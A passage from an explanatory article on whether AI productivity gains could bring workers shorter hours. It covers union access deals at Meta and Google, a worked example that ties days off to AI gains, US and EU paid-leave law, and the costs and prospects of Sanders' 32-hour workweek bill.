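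In September, Meta agreed to let a different union, Prospect, speak directly to its employees in Britain, its first union access agreement there (Telecompaper, *Meta reaches voluntary access agreement with UK trade union*). Prospect can approach staff about joining, and Meta will tell them of their right to join (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union strikes deal with Meta to open up access*). Collins (2026), in *Meta gives Prospect Union access to UK employees ahead of new deadline*, linked the deal to Britain's Employment Rights Act 2025, so a change in the law probably helped Prospect gain access. Google made a similar agreement with Prospect by early November (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*).

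Prospect's access agreement lets it recruit at Meta but doesn't oblige the company to negotiate over pay or hours. In the United States, just under 6% of private technology workers belong to a union, a labour researcher told Bansal. Freedman's union at Google, founded in 2021, is asking for voluntary exit packages before forced layoffs and an end to quotas for performance ratings. He said it could make "more powerful demands" once jobs were safer. Even workers who organise are less likely to push for time off when they fear layoffs, because keeping their jobs is more urgent.

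### Putting AI gains into a contract

None of the organising reported at Meta has produced an agreement to exchange AI gains for shorter hours. A 2018 deal in Germany, unrelated to AI, shows how a union can bargain for time. The metalworkers' union IG Metall won a new yearly payment, and members who worked shifts or cared for children or relatives could take eight days off instead.

A contract at Meta could link the number of days to how much AI had raised productivity. The two sides would then have to agree on a measure. Suppose staff received an eighth of the time that AI saved, close to the share that three days off would take from an 11% gain. With 227 working days a year:

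| Measure of the gain | Rise | Days off per person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cautious estimate | 2% | About half a day |
| New and improved features | 36% | 7.5 |
| Code changes to internal systems | 220% | 19.5 |

A union would prefer the last row and Meta the first. Neither row measures hours saved, and if days off depended on code changes, engineers would have reason to split their work into smaller changes. A fixed number of days off, with a review after a year or two, would be cruder but easier to agree on. OpenAI's proposal for trials run with unions would work similarly, since both sides could see whether output held up before making the shorter week permanent.

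### Paid vacation in American and European law

U.S. federal law doesn't require employers to provide paid vacation. A few states require paid leave that workers can use for any reason, typically about a week a year. Equitable Growth's *Overworked America* (2016) identifies the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 as the only federal law that sets rules for work schedules. The act requires overtime pay for many workers after 40 hours a week.

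In the European Union, the Working Time Directive entitles every worker to at least four weeks of paid annual leave. Employers can't pay workers instead of giving them this leave, except for unused leave when a job ends. This removes the minimum from competition, since taking four weeks off isn't an unusual request and no competitor in the EU can offer less. Workers can still compete by giving up leave above the minimum or by answering messages while on leave.

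Meta offers four weeks of leave, according to one unnamed person cited by 凤凰网, so European law would add little. The main difference is that Meta could reduce its allowance at any time, as it did when it cancelled Meta Days, while European employers must give at least four weeks. The paid-vacation bill that Sanders introduced in August would guarantee only two weeks.

### The Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act

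Sanders presents his other bill as a fair return to workers for AI. The version he introduced in 2024 would lower the overtime threshold from 40 hours a week to 32 over four years. Employers would have to pay time and a half after eight hours in a day and double pay after twelve, and they couldn't cut weekly pay or benefits because of the shorter week. People could still work 40 hours, but their employers would have to pay overtime for the last eight.

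Suppose a business needs 160 hours of work a week and pays each person $1,000 for 40 hours. After the change, it pays each person $1,000 for 32 hours, or $31.25 an hour, and overtime costs $46.88 an hour.

| How the business covers the work | Weekly wages |
| --- | --- |
| Before: four people at 40 hours | $4,000 |
| Four people at 40 hours, eight of them overtime | $5,500 |
| Five people at 32 hours | $5,000 |
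| Four people at 32 hours, each producing 25% more per hour | $4,000 |

Supporters hope employers will choose one of the options in the last two rows. Hiring a fifth person is cheaper than paying overtime, at least before counting training and benefits, so the bill encourages employers to share work among more people.

The main economic objection is that hiring the fifth person still costs 25% more than before. A business with thin margins might raise prices or employ fewer people instead. Supporters answer that productivity will grow during the transition and that AI will speed up that growth. But at 2% a year, roughly the long-run American rate, productivity rises by only about 8% in four years. It would take about 11 years to rise by 25%, and workers would have to go without real pay rises throughout. A four-year schedule therefore needs much faster growth than usual, or large savings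 from reorganising work as in the four-day week trials, so a slower schedule would be easier to defend.

Some work is also hard to do in fewer hours. An AI tool may help a nurse write up notes faster, but a hospital ward needs someone there all night. Supporters can reply that tired nurses make mistakes and that hospitals could hire more staff, which is reasonable where there are nurses to hire and money to pay them. Employers could also recover part of the cost by giving smaller raises in later years, even if nobody's pay fell at first. Workers would then be paying for some of the free time themselves. Many might accept that, but the promise of no loss of pay understates what the bill would cost them.

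The bill is unlikely to pass. Versions introduced in 2021, 2023 and 2024 never reached a floor vote in either chamber. Sanders and Takano reintroduced it in September 2026, and they will have to introduce it again if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

Even if the 32-hour workweek bill passed, it would probably do little for the person who asked about Meta Days. The overtime rules exempt most salaried professionals, including well-paid software engineers, and the 2024 version of the bill would have lowered the overtime threshold only for workers those rules cover. Meta could keep its engineers working 40 hours or more without paying them overtime. A 32-hour standard elsewhere might gradually change what the engineers expect from an employer, but they would still have to persuade Meta to shorten their hours or find another job.
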